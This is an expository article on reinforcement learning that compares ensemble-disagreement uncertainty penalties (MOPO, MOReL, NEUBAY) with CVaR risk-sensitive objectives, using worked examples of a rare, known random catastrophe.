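# Uncertainty penalties and risk-sensitive objectives for known random catastrophes

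## Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of caution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Most agents are trained to get the best result on average. A good average is not enough when a single bad outcome can wreck a machine or kill a patient, so researchers have developed two ways to make agents more careful. One steers the agent away from situations about which it has little data. The other gives the agent's worst outcomes more weight than its typical ones. Because the two methods respond to different kinds of uncertainty, one can miss a danger that the other addresses. The hardest case is a rare catastrophe that happens by chance and whose odds the agent has already learned.

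### The parts of the problem

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example in which an agent has to cross a grid of two tiles by five and reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the tile it stands on. An action is a move to another tile. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, which is minus 1 for every step and plus 10 at the goal.

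The return is the total reward the agent collects in one run, so a walk of six steps to the goal has a return of 4. In longer problems, designers usually discount later rewards. They choose a factor γ a little below 1 and multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 when γ is 0.99.

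The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over many runs. On the grid, a wind blows the agent off the cliff 5 percent of the time if it walks along the ledge. The ledge route is shorter and has an expected return of 4.8, while the safe route has a return of exactly 4. Clements and colleagues trained some agents only to maximize the average, and these took the ledge despite the falls. Agents that penalized actions with variable outcomes learned to take the safe route.

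A world model is a learned model of an environment. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, note that the term now also covers general-purpose simulators, but in reinforcement learning it often means a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward predictor. A policy can practise in such a model without causing real harm, but it also learns from the model's errors. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, describe how a naively trained policy ends up choosing actions that earn high reward only in the model.

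In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn the best policy it can from a fixed dataset recorded under another policy, with no further trials. This suits settings where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies coverage as the central difficulty. If the policy that produced the data never entered a state that the best policy would pass through, the dataset holds no information about what to do there. Designers have mostly responded with pessimism about actions outside the data, which *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the field's dominant design principle.

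### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as relevant data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in outcomes that remains no matter how much data of the same kind the agent collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a foreign word. Even the best model of a coin flip gives only the odds of heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can resolve that uncertainty with a dictionary.

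A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two coins, one known to be fair and one whose bias is completely unknown. The probability of heads is one half for both. To tell such cases apart, many learners use an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on the same task, commonly from different random starting points. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the members to doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if the doctors are confident but contradict each other.

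The law of total variance turns this into arithmetic. Suppose that an ensemble has M members and that member m predicts an outcome with mean μₘ and variance σₘ². Pick a member at random, then draw an outcome from its prediction. The variance of the result is

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. In words, total variance equals the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their means. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the same law for neural networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's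 Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) applies it to an ensemble of five networks that differ only in their random seeds.

As the members learn from more examples of the same process, their means converge and the variance of those means approaches zero. The average of the variances settles at the true variance of the outcome, and may rise or fall on the way.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the separation, using entropy instead of variance, on an artificial curve with uneven noise. They sampled 750 points, clustered in three places. The epistemic estimate was high between the clusters and low inside them, while the total uncertainty did not show where new data would help. On a harder problem, in which an agent that drifts past one edge lands back at the other, the epistemic estimate was highest where the dynamics were difficult to learn, not where the data were scarcest. The amount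 of data needed to remove epistemic uncertainty therefore varies from place to place.

### A gamble at one in a thousand

An agent must choose between a gamble and a certain payoff of 0. The gamble has a payoff of 5 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001. Its mean payoff is 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 3.995, and its standard deviation is about 32. The agent makes only this decision and receives no later payoffs, so its return equals the payoff. An agent that maximises its average return always takes the gamble.

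Whether that is foolish depends on what the loss stands for. A bookmaker who plays a million rounds can expect to make 3,995,000, with a standard deviation of about 32,000, so occasional losses are acceptable. If the 1,000 stands for a patient's death, later gains do not make up for it, and the chance of at least one death in 693 rounds is about one half.

Two hypothetical agents had to learn the odds by playing. The first has tried the gamble ten times, and there is a 99 percent chance that it has seen only wins. Ten straight wins are consistent with both a loss rate of zero and the true rate. They would also occur 60 percent of the time at a loss rate of 1 in 20, at which the gamble loses about 45 a round on average. Since the gamble breaks even at a loss rate of about 1 in 200, ten trials are too few to settle whether it is worth taking on average. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more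 trials would remove it.

The second agent has tried the gamble ten million times and has seen about 10,000 losses. Its estimate of the loss rate typically has a relative error of about 1 percent, and its estimate of the mean payoff is typically off by about 0.01. More trials would improve these estimates very little. But the next round is as dangerous as the first. The standard deviation of a single payoff is still about 32, and the chance of losing 1,000 is still one in 1,000. The loss is a known stochastic catastrophe, a rare and severe outcome that happens by chance and whose probability the agent has estimated well.

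When losses are rare, disagreement between models' mean payoffs can look negligible even if the models differ on whether a catastrophe is possible at all. Suppose an ensemble has two models, one with a loss rate of zero and the other with a loss rate of 2 in 1,000, which is twice the true rate. Their mean payoffs are 5 and 2.99, so the variance of the means is only about 1, while the average of the two variances is about 1,008. Under the law of total variance, 99.9 percent of the total is therefore aleatoric.

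### Where chance ends depends on what the agent observes

Suppose the loss in the gamble comes from a machine breaking down because of a worn bearing. Breakdowns are pure chance to an agent that sees only the on-switch. If the agent also has a vibration sensor that gives a warning before every breakdown and at no other time, it can predict them all. It then runs the machine unless there is a warning. Its average payoff rises to 4.995 a round, and the standard deviation drops from about 32 to about 0.16.

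The machine is the same in both cases, and only the description of the state changed. Murphy makes a similar point about an agent in a maze, where the sight of a door may match many locations that each require a different move. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that uses only price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and adding the location explains much of the difference.

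However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features, such as extra observations, generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the learner has more to fit and needs more data. In the bearing example, a warning comes once in 1,000 rounds, so an agent that does not already know what the warning means will need thousands of rounds to find out.

The boundary also depends on the kind of model. If a learner can fit only straight lines to a curve, some error will remain however much data it gets. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that some researchers call this error aleatoric because no model in the chosen class can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better class would.

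Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example. All the training data come from one place, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At a second place, a hidden bit fixes the outcome, and the flips carry no information about that bit. A million more flips would teach the learner nothing about the second place, but one observation there would reveal the outcome. If a small share of the data does come from the second place, the learner's uncertainty about it shrinks, but the amount of data required is inversely proportional to that share. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to some way of collecting data, which is why the definition of epistemic uncertainty includes the word "relevant". This is a problem for offline learning, where more recordings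 of the same policy may never include the actions that policy avoided.

The distinction still holds, but it depends on what the agent observes, which models it can fit and where its data come from. Once a designer has fixed these, the two terms have definite meanings. "Known odds" are the odds given the agent's observations, so an agent with a better sensor might face different ones.

### Two forms of caution

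Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument, popular among Bayesian statisticians, that a decision-maker doesn't need the distinction, because an agent forced to choose now can act on its overall probabilities and ignore where they came from. They answer that agents can often decline, wait or gather more data. More data is useful to the agent that has seen ten trials but almost useless to the one that has seen ten million.

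In reinforcement learning with world models, designers penalise epistemic uncertainty or have the agent seek it out, whereas a policy has to be robust to aleatoric uncertainty (*Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*, 2026). An uncertainty penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the estimated epistemic uncertainty, usually the disagreement among an ensemble of models, so that the policy keeps to states and actions the models predict well. A risk-sensitive objective replaces the average return with a measure of the bad outcomes, most often the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

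The gamble shows why the choice between them matters. After ten million trials the models agree, so a penalty on their disagreement subtracts almost nothing. If the first ten trials are all wins, the average of the worst recorded outcomes is 5, because no loss has been recorded. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) argue for prediction in general that neither safeguard is enough alone, because it is dangerous to trust a precise distribution of losses that may be wrong, and considering only the mean gives no protection against rare, large losses. Rigter and colleagues want a policy to avoid the risk of a bad outcome whichever kind of uncertainty it comes from. The questions are how far each form of caution protects an agent against a known random catastrophe, and what an algorithm must learn before it can provide both.

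## Penalising disagreement between learned models

An agent that practises in a world model needs some way to tell where the model is reliable. The usual method trains an ensemble of N models on the same dataset. For a state s and an action a, the spread of their mean predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate u(s,a). The policy then trains in the learned models, or a planner searches them, with a reduced reward:

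r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

The designer chooses the weight λ. When λ is 3, an action with a predicted reward of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a penalised reward of 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

### The argument for the penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved that with a good enough u, the penalised return never exceeds the true one. Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its true expected return from state s. At each step the model may send the agent to better or worse states than the real environment would. The error at that step is

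G(s,a) = (average V of the next state under the model) − (average V of the next state in reality)

The expected return in the model exceeds the true expected return by exactly γ times the discounted sum of these errors over a run in the model.

Nobody can compute G, because V is unknown, but G has a ceiling. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, V is never larger than r_max/(1 − γ). The size of G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and the real distribution of next states. (To measure that distance, take any function with values between −1 and 1 and compare its averages under the two distributions. The largest possible gap is the distance.) Now suppose that u is at least as large as this distance everywhere, and set λ = γr_max/(1 − γ). The penalty removes at least as much reward as the model's errors could have added, so

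true expected return ≥ expected return in the model with reward r − λu

A policy that does well under the penalised reward therefore does at least as well in reality. The proof also shows that the learned policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the discounted uncertainty that the other policy would encounter in the model. The policy that collected the data encounters little uncertainty there, so the learned policy should roughly match or beat it. If the model is perfect and u is zero everywhere, training recovers the optimal policy.

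Optimal here means best on average. An agent with a perfect model of the one-in-a-thousand gamble incurs no penalty and takes the gamble. The guarantee covers errors in the model but not bad luck.

The theorem also requires a u that provably bounds the model's error. Yu and colleagues had no such estimate, so they used a heuristic one and tuned λ by hand, which often worked. In one test, the data showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as well. The penalised policy had an average return of 4,017, against 2,971 for the same method without the penalty and 1,809 for the best run in the data. In another test, the data showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running only straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The method scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

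But on hopping data that mixed expert and mediocre runs, the penalised policy scored 24, the unpenalised version 56, and plain imitation of the data 112, on a scale where an expert scores 100. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails in this way, falling short of expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

### Ending the run, and the scheme today

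*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead of a graduated penalty. If the largest gap between any two ensemble members' predictions exceeds a threshold, the method treats the state-action pair as unknown and moves the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. With a reward of −1 per step and γ at 0.99, entering HALT gives a return of −100. The return in this pessimistic model can exceed the true return only by error terms that vanish as the dataset grows.

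Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies without the HALT safeguard. These improved at first, but in three of the four simulated robots their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, as the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. With HALT, learning was steady. The two designs differ mainly in how they treat a short stretch of unfamiliar states. Yu and colleagues point out that a sliding penalty lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, whereas a hard limit ends the run at the first uncertain step.

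Both papers date from 2020, and researchers still build on them. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the penalty and the pessimistic model as parts that designers can combine. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the forced ending but sets the reward after it to zero. This is a milder deterrent, and in a task where every further step brings a negative reward, the forced ending could even attract the agent.

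In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied the penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their u is the variance of the mean predictions of five ensemble members. The penalty does not include the noise level that each member also predicts. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but collided with things or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still, while a value of 1 worked. They also trained a walking policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot, some 180,000 transitions, and ran it on the hardware. They report that the penalty alone did not make learning from those recordings fully stable, partly because the recordings lacked labels for contact with the ground, and that extra simulated data can help.

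The best λ depends on the task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls r − λu a common formulation, and compares policies that continue to learn after deployment. The policy that accepted the most uncertainty did best when the task had changed, and the most cautious one did best when it had not. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, found that scores were similarly sensitive to the weight on a related penalty, which measures disagreement between networks that predict the return instead of the next state. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on one walking dataset and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping dataset.

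### Why the penalty fades

Whatever value the designer gives λ, u shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose an event has probability p and the agent has seen n independent trials. The observed frequency typically misses p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is its standard error. In the gamble, a loss leaves the agent 1,005 worse off than a win, so the mean payoff is 5 − 1,005p, and the error in the mean is 1,005 times the error in p.

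| Trials | Expected losses | Typical error in the loss rate | Typical error in the mean payoff | Standard deviation of one payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 32 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 32 |

A hundred times more data makes the error ten times smaller, while the danger in the last column stays the same. The mean payoff is about 4, so if the spread of the ensemble matches the error in that mean, λ must exceed about 4 after 1,000 trials, and about 400 after ten million, for the agent to decline the gamble. Raising λ in proportion to √n would keep the agent declining, but the same λ applies to every action, so the agent would also remain as wary of harmless, well-studied actions as it was at the start.

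The same rate appears in the general theory. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound on the distance between the real environment and a model fitted to the data. With high probability, the distance at a given state and action is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of times that pair occurs in the dataset. The sampling error in the guarantee of Kidambi and colleagues also falls as 1/√n. Each pair has its own count, so a penalty can be negligible on a busy road and still large on a side street recorded twice.

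The penalty is meant to keep the agent from relying on an inaccurate model. After ten million trials the model is accurate, so none of this is a defect in the penalty.

### A catastrophe recorded once

Before the penalty fades, it can respond strongly to a single recorded disaster, depending on how the members receive their data. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on its own resample, drawn at random from the n records with replacement until it again has n records. Suppose that 1,000 trials of the gamble include exactly one loss. Each draw misses that record with probability 0.999, so the whole resample omits it with probability

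(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

About 37 percent of members therefore have no copy of the loss in their data and estimate the mean payoff at 5. Another 37 percent have one copy and estimate 3.995. About 18 percent have two copies and estimate 2.99, and the remaining 8 percent or so have three or more. The standard deviation of these estimates is about 1, which agrees with the standard error in the table. In an ensemble of five, the chance that no member has a copy of the loss is about 0.7 percent.

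With ten losses on record, only about one resample in 22,000 omits all of them, though the number of copies still varies by about a third from member to member. With 10,000 losses on record, the members' estimates are nearly identical, even though the danger remains.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement can also vanish while the agent still knows too little. The simplest case is when the data contain no catastrophe. A thousand trials of the gamble contain no loss with probability 0.999^1,000, which is again about 0.37. Every resample of those trials then contains no loss either, so all the members estimate a loss rate of zero and don't disagree. Yet even if the true loss rate were 3 in 1,000, a thousand trials would contain no loss about one time in 20.

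Many ensembles do not resample the data for each member. Kidambi and colleagues trained all their members on the same data, varying only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If such members estimated the loss rate by counting losses, they would all get the same answer, whether the data held ten trials or ten million. Neural networks do disagree, because they fill the gaps between data points in different ways. Their disagreement therefore depends on how each network generalises, and it need not match the statistical error in the estimated probability of a rare event.

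Members may also share parts. In the robot model of Li and colleagues, the five members are separate output layers on top of one recurrent network, which summarises the robot's recent motion. If the summary drops a detail that would give warning of a fall, none of the five can use it. The recordings from the physical robot also came from an expert policy and contained no falls or collisions, so no member was trained on a fall. Li and colleagues found that the spread rose with the model's actual error as predictions extended further ahead. This is good evidence that the spread is informative in ordinary use, but it does not show how the members would behave when the robot is about to fall.

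A shared assumption about the form of the answer can cause the same problem. The models in all three of these projects predict a normal distribution. If such models learned the gamble's payoff from unlimited data, every member would correctly estimate a mean of about 4 and a standard deviation of about 32. But under a normal distribution with those values, the agent loses something on 45 percent of rounds, and a loss of 1,000 is practically impossible because it lies more than 31 standard deviations from the mean. In reality the agent loses once in 1,000 rounds, and always loses 1,000. More data would not correct the mistake, and a penalty on disagreement would not respond to it, because every member makes it.

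Adding members to an ensemble helps when it has too few. When Ni and colleagues cut theirs from 100 members to 5, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 65.9. But a larger ensemble does not correct an error that all its members share.

### MOPO's penalty on noise

The version of the penalty that Yu and colleagues actually ran does not measure disagreement between mean predictions. Each member of their ensemble predicts a mean and a noise level for the next state and reward, and the penalty uses the largest noise level that any member predicts:

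u(s,a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖

where Σᵢ is the noise predicted by member i and the bars stand for its overall size. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that covered both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they took the maximum to be on the safe side. They acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee.

This penalty need not shrink as data accumulates, because the predicted noise settles at the true noise. After ten million trials of the gamble, the predicted noise is still about 32, so the agent declines whenever λ is above about 0.13. MOPO as implemented can thus protect an agent from a known random catastrophe, although the theory behind it gives no reason to expect this.

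The protection is crude because the penalty applies to variation in outcomes whether or not it is harmful. Consider a lottery ticket that costs nothing, pays 1,005 with probability 0.001 and otherwise pays 0. The odds and the gap between the two outcomes are the same as in the gamble, so the standard deviation is also about 32. The ticket's mean is only about 1, so the agent turns it down at any λ above about 0.03. Every λ large enough to keep the agent out of the dangerous gamble also makes it refuse the free ticket. The members predict the next state as well as the reward, so an agent may also avoid an action because an irrelevant sensor reading fluctuates.

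Later papers describe the penalty in different ways. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, list MOPO among the methods that use the spread of ensemble predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* correctly gives the formula as the maximum standard deviation across an ensemble of probabilistic models, but calls it simply the uncertainty of the model. Li and colleagues also aim to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but the penalty in their adaptation of MOPO uses only the variance of the means, so it measures only epistemic uncertainty.

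Taken literally, the formula measures aleatoric uncertainty, since it doesn't compare one member's mean with another's. This is accurate where data are plentiful. Where data are thin, each network's noise prediction is unreliable and the largest of them may well be high, so the penalty can also reflect epistemic uncertainty. It then measures a mixture of the two, which varies from place to place and which nobody controls. A designer who wants to know whether a MOPO-style agent will stay cautious as data accumulate has to check which u the code computes.

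Lin and colleagues tested MOPO on a task dominated by chance, in which an agent had to sell a holding of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moved at random. MOPO scored 64.7, with a standard deviation of 21.8 between training runs. Their own method scored 101.6, and TD3+BC, a simple method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, scored 100.4. A penalty on noise could well do badly in a task that is noisy throughout, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because COMBO, a related method that makes no explicit estimate of uncertainty, scored even lower, at 55.0.

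### The case for dropping the penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether agents should avoid the unknown. Their example has two slot machines, called arms. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, so the ensemble's members disagree about ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0. If the penalty on disagreement is large enough, the agent spends all 100 of its test-time pulls on arm 0, however good arm 1 is.

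Their alternative treats each member of the ensemble as a possible world and trains the policy to get the best average return across all of them. The policy depends on what has happened so far, so the agent can try arm 1 a few times and then settle on the better arm. If arm 1 gives a reward 10 percent of the time, ten trial pulls lower the agent's expected return from 50 to about 46. If arm 1 gives a reward 90 percent of the time, the agent can collect about 90 instead of 50. In their tests, the agent without a penalty did slightly worse than the cautious one when arm 1 was the worse arm, and much better when arm 1 was the better arm.

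Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to simulated robots. It uses disagreement to decide when to stop an imagined run, without penalising it. A run ends once disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the dataset. The agent then relies on its own estimate of the remaining return, instead of receiving a punishment as in MOReL. Long runs were essential. Without a penalty, an agent tends to overestimate the return beyond the end of an imagined run. After H steps that estimate is weighted by only γ^H, so a longer run reduces the effect of the error. NEUBAY's runs often lasted 64 to 512 steps.

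NEUBAY set new best average scores on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. On the 12 walking and running datasets in the D4RL benchmark, it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best cautious method. It ranked among the top methods on 10 of the 18 datasets where the data came from poor policies or covered a moderate range of situations, but on only 3 of the 15 with competent but narrow data.

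Ni and colleagues also added the penalty back without changing anything else. On the same 12 datasets, small weights made almost no difference, and the largest weight cut the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. In maze tasks, even the smallest weight cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. But on one hopping dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These results refute the idea that an offline agent always needs a penalty, but they do not show that penalties are useless, and Ni and colleagues do not claim that they are.

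All these scores are average returns, and an average is the wrong measure when an error cannot be undone. The slot-machine agent profits from trying arm 1 because a bad pull costs at most one payoff and leaves 99 more pulls. Suppose instead that arm 1 either pays 90 percent of the time or wrecks the machine on the first pull, and that the agent gives the good case a probability of 60 percent. An agent that maximises its average return still pulls arm 1, even after counting the pulls it could lose, because it expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 payoffs from arm 1 and only 50 from arm 0. It wrecks the machine 40 percent of the time, and then has no pulls left in which to use what it learned. A large enough penalty on disagreement would have kept it on arm 0.

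Ni and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and say that designers can bring the penalty back in safety-critical domains. In their experiments, they followed common practice and chose two of the algorithm's settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment and keeping the best. Safety-critical domains don't allow this, because test runs on a patient or an expensive machine could themselves cause the harm.

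The dispute is about how to act in ignorance, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice after ten million trials of the gamble. With or without the penalty, the agent maximises an average, so it accepts the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000.

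## Optimising the worst outcomes with CVaR

To decline the one-in-a-thousand gamble when it knows the odds, an agent needs an objective that weights the loss by more than its probability. The usual choice is CVaR, which comes from finance. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes it as a gold standard in banking regulation.

### Value at risk and CVaR

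CVaR builds on an older measure, the value at risk (VaR), which marks the boundary of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a return Z,

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

In the gamble, a payoff of −1,000 has a probability of 0.001, so at α = 0.1 the VaR is 5. It would still be 5 if the loss were a million. An agent that maximised VaR would take the gamble, because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the boundary are.

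CVaR averages everything beyond the boundary:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

If the return has a smooth distribution, this equals the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR. That shortcut fails for the gamble, where every outcome is at or below 5 and the shortcut returns the ordinary mean. The correct calculation takes exactly a tenth of the probability, starting from the worst outcome. That tenth consists of 0.001 for the loss and 0.099 for wins:

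CVaR₀.₁ = (0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.099 × 5) / 0.1 = −5.05

Declining has a CVaR of 0, so the agent declines, although the gamble's mean payoff is 3.995. More data does not change the decision, because after ten million trials the agent's estimate of the gamble's CVaR is typically within about 0.1 of the true value, −5.05, and further trials tend to bring it closer.

A smaller α makes the objective more cautious. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Finance often gives the level as 1 − α instead. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists 90, 95 and 99 percent as common levels, which correspond to an α of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

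Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, recommends CVaR partly because it is coherent, meaning it satisfies four conditions of rational risk assessment. One condition is that the risk of two positions combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates this condition. For example, if two independent gambles each lose 1,000 with probability 0.06 and otherwise pay 5, each has a VaR of 5 at α = 0.1. But the chance that at least one loses is about 0.116, which exceeds α, so the VaR of the pair is −995.

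Another condition is that an option must not rank below an alternative if it never does worse. Subtracting a variance penalty from the mean violates this condition, as the refusal of the free lottery ticket showed. At α = 0.1, taking the ticket and refusing it both have a CVaR of 0, so CVaR gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest average. With that rule, the agent takes the ticket and still declines the gamble.

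### CVaR as an optimisation problem

Computing CVaR from its definition requires finding the VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids this step. For returns, it reads

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − Z)₊] }

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number η is a target, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. For the gamble at α = 0.1, a target of 0 gives 0 − 10 × 0.001 × 1,000 = −10. A target of 10 gives about −50, because the ordinary payoff of 5 now falls short as well. The best target is 5, which gives 5 − 10 × 0.001 × 1,005 = −5.05. The maximising target is the VaR, so the search finds both numbers at once.

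The formula replaces a statement about the tail with an ordinary average, which a program can estimate from samples. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to choose a portfolio of shares and bonds by linear programming, a fast, standard method. They also proved that if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor's required average return is binding, the portfolio with the best CVaR also has the smallest variance, for any α up to 0.5. So CVaR differs from a variance penalty only when the tail has some other shape.

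A normal distribution with the gamble's mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of about −52 at α = 0.1, ten times worse than the true value. At α = 0.001 its CVaR is about −103, but the true value is −1,000. A model that gets the shape of the distribution wrong can therefore make the agent too cautious at one level of α and far too bold at another.

### CVaR as protection against errors in the model

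CVaR also has a dual form, which describes the same number as a worst-case average:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α for every outcome and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is a factor that multiplies each outcome's probability, chosen by an imaginary adversary to make the average as low as possible. The adversary can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. At α = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of a loss from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers the probability of a win to 0.99. The average becomes 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, which is again −5.05.

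The same figure is therefore the average over the worst tenth of outcomes if the estimated odds are right. It is also the lowest average payoff the agent could face if the true loss rate were anything up to ten times the estimate.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this result to runs of many steps. Their adversary may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, but the product of these factors along any run must not exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, an adversary who makes one unlucky transition five times as likely can at most double the probability of another in the same run, and so can't make the worst happen at every step. They conclude that maximising CVaR makes a policy robust to errors in the transition probabilities, within that limit.

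This protection has two limits. The first is that the adversary changes probabilities by multiplying them, so, as Godbout and Durand point out, it can affect only events whose probability is above zero. An agent that estimates a loss rate of zero therefore accepts the gamble at every α.

The other limit is that a single budget cannot fully serve both purposes. If the agent estimates a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 but the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −15.1, not the estimated −5.05. Löhr and colleagues stress that CVaR depends most on the small probabilities in the tail, which learners estimate least reliably. If the estimate is far enough off, the true distribution can lie outside the set that the adversary may choose from. One response is to apply CVaR to the predictions of an ensemble.

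### How a rare catastrophe is diluted

Now raise the gamble's ordinary payment from 5 to 12 and leave the catastrophe as it was. At α = 0.1,

CVaR₀.₁ = (0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.099 × 12) / 0.1 = 1.88

The agent accepts, even though the loss is as likely and as severe as before. Ordinary wins make up 99 percent of the "worst tenth", and a higher payment on those wins offsets the loss.

In general, if a loss of 1,000 has probability p, the ordinary payment is w and p is no larger than α, then

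CVaR_α = w − (p/α)(w + 1,000)

The agent acts as if the loss had probability p/α. For the gamble, this gives the following values.

| α | Loss probability the agent acts on | CVaR when the payment is 5 | Payment above which the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.995 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −5.05 | 10.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −95.5 | 111.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | −1,000 | none |

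CVaR multiplies the weight of a catastrophe rarer than α by at most 1/α. The agent therefore requires a larger reward to accept the danger, but it will still accept if the reward is large enough. With a loss of 10,000 and α = 0.1, for example, it refuses a reward of 12 but accepts anything above about 101. Making the loss larger in the reward function has a similar effect.

At α = 0.001 the catastrophe fills the entire tail, so no payment is enough to make the agent accept the risk. This amounts to a ban only while α is no larger than the loss probability. If the loss became ten times rarer, the agent would act as if its probability were 0.1 and accept any payment above 111. Another drawback is that the agent would rather lose 999 for certain than run a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 1,000, because only the worst thousandth of outcomes counts.

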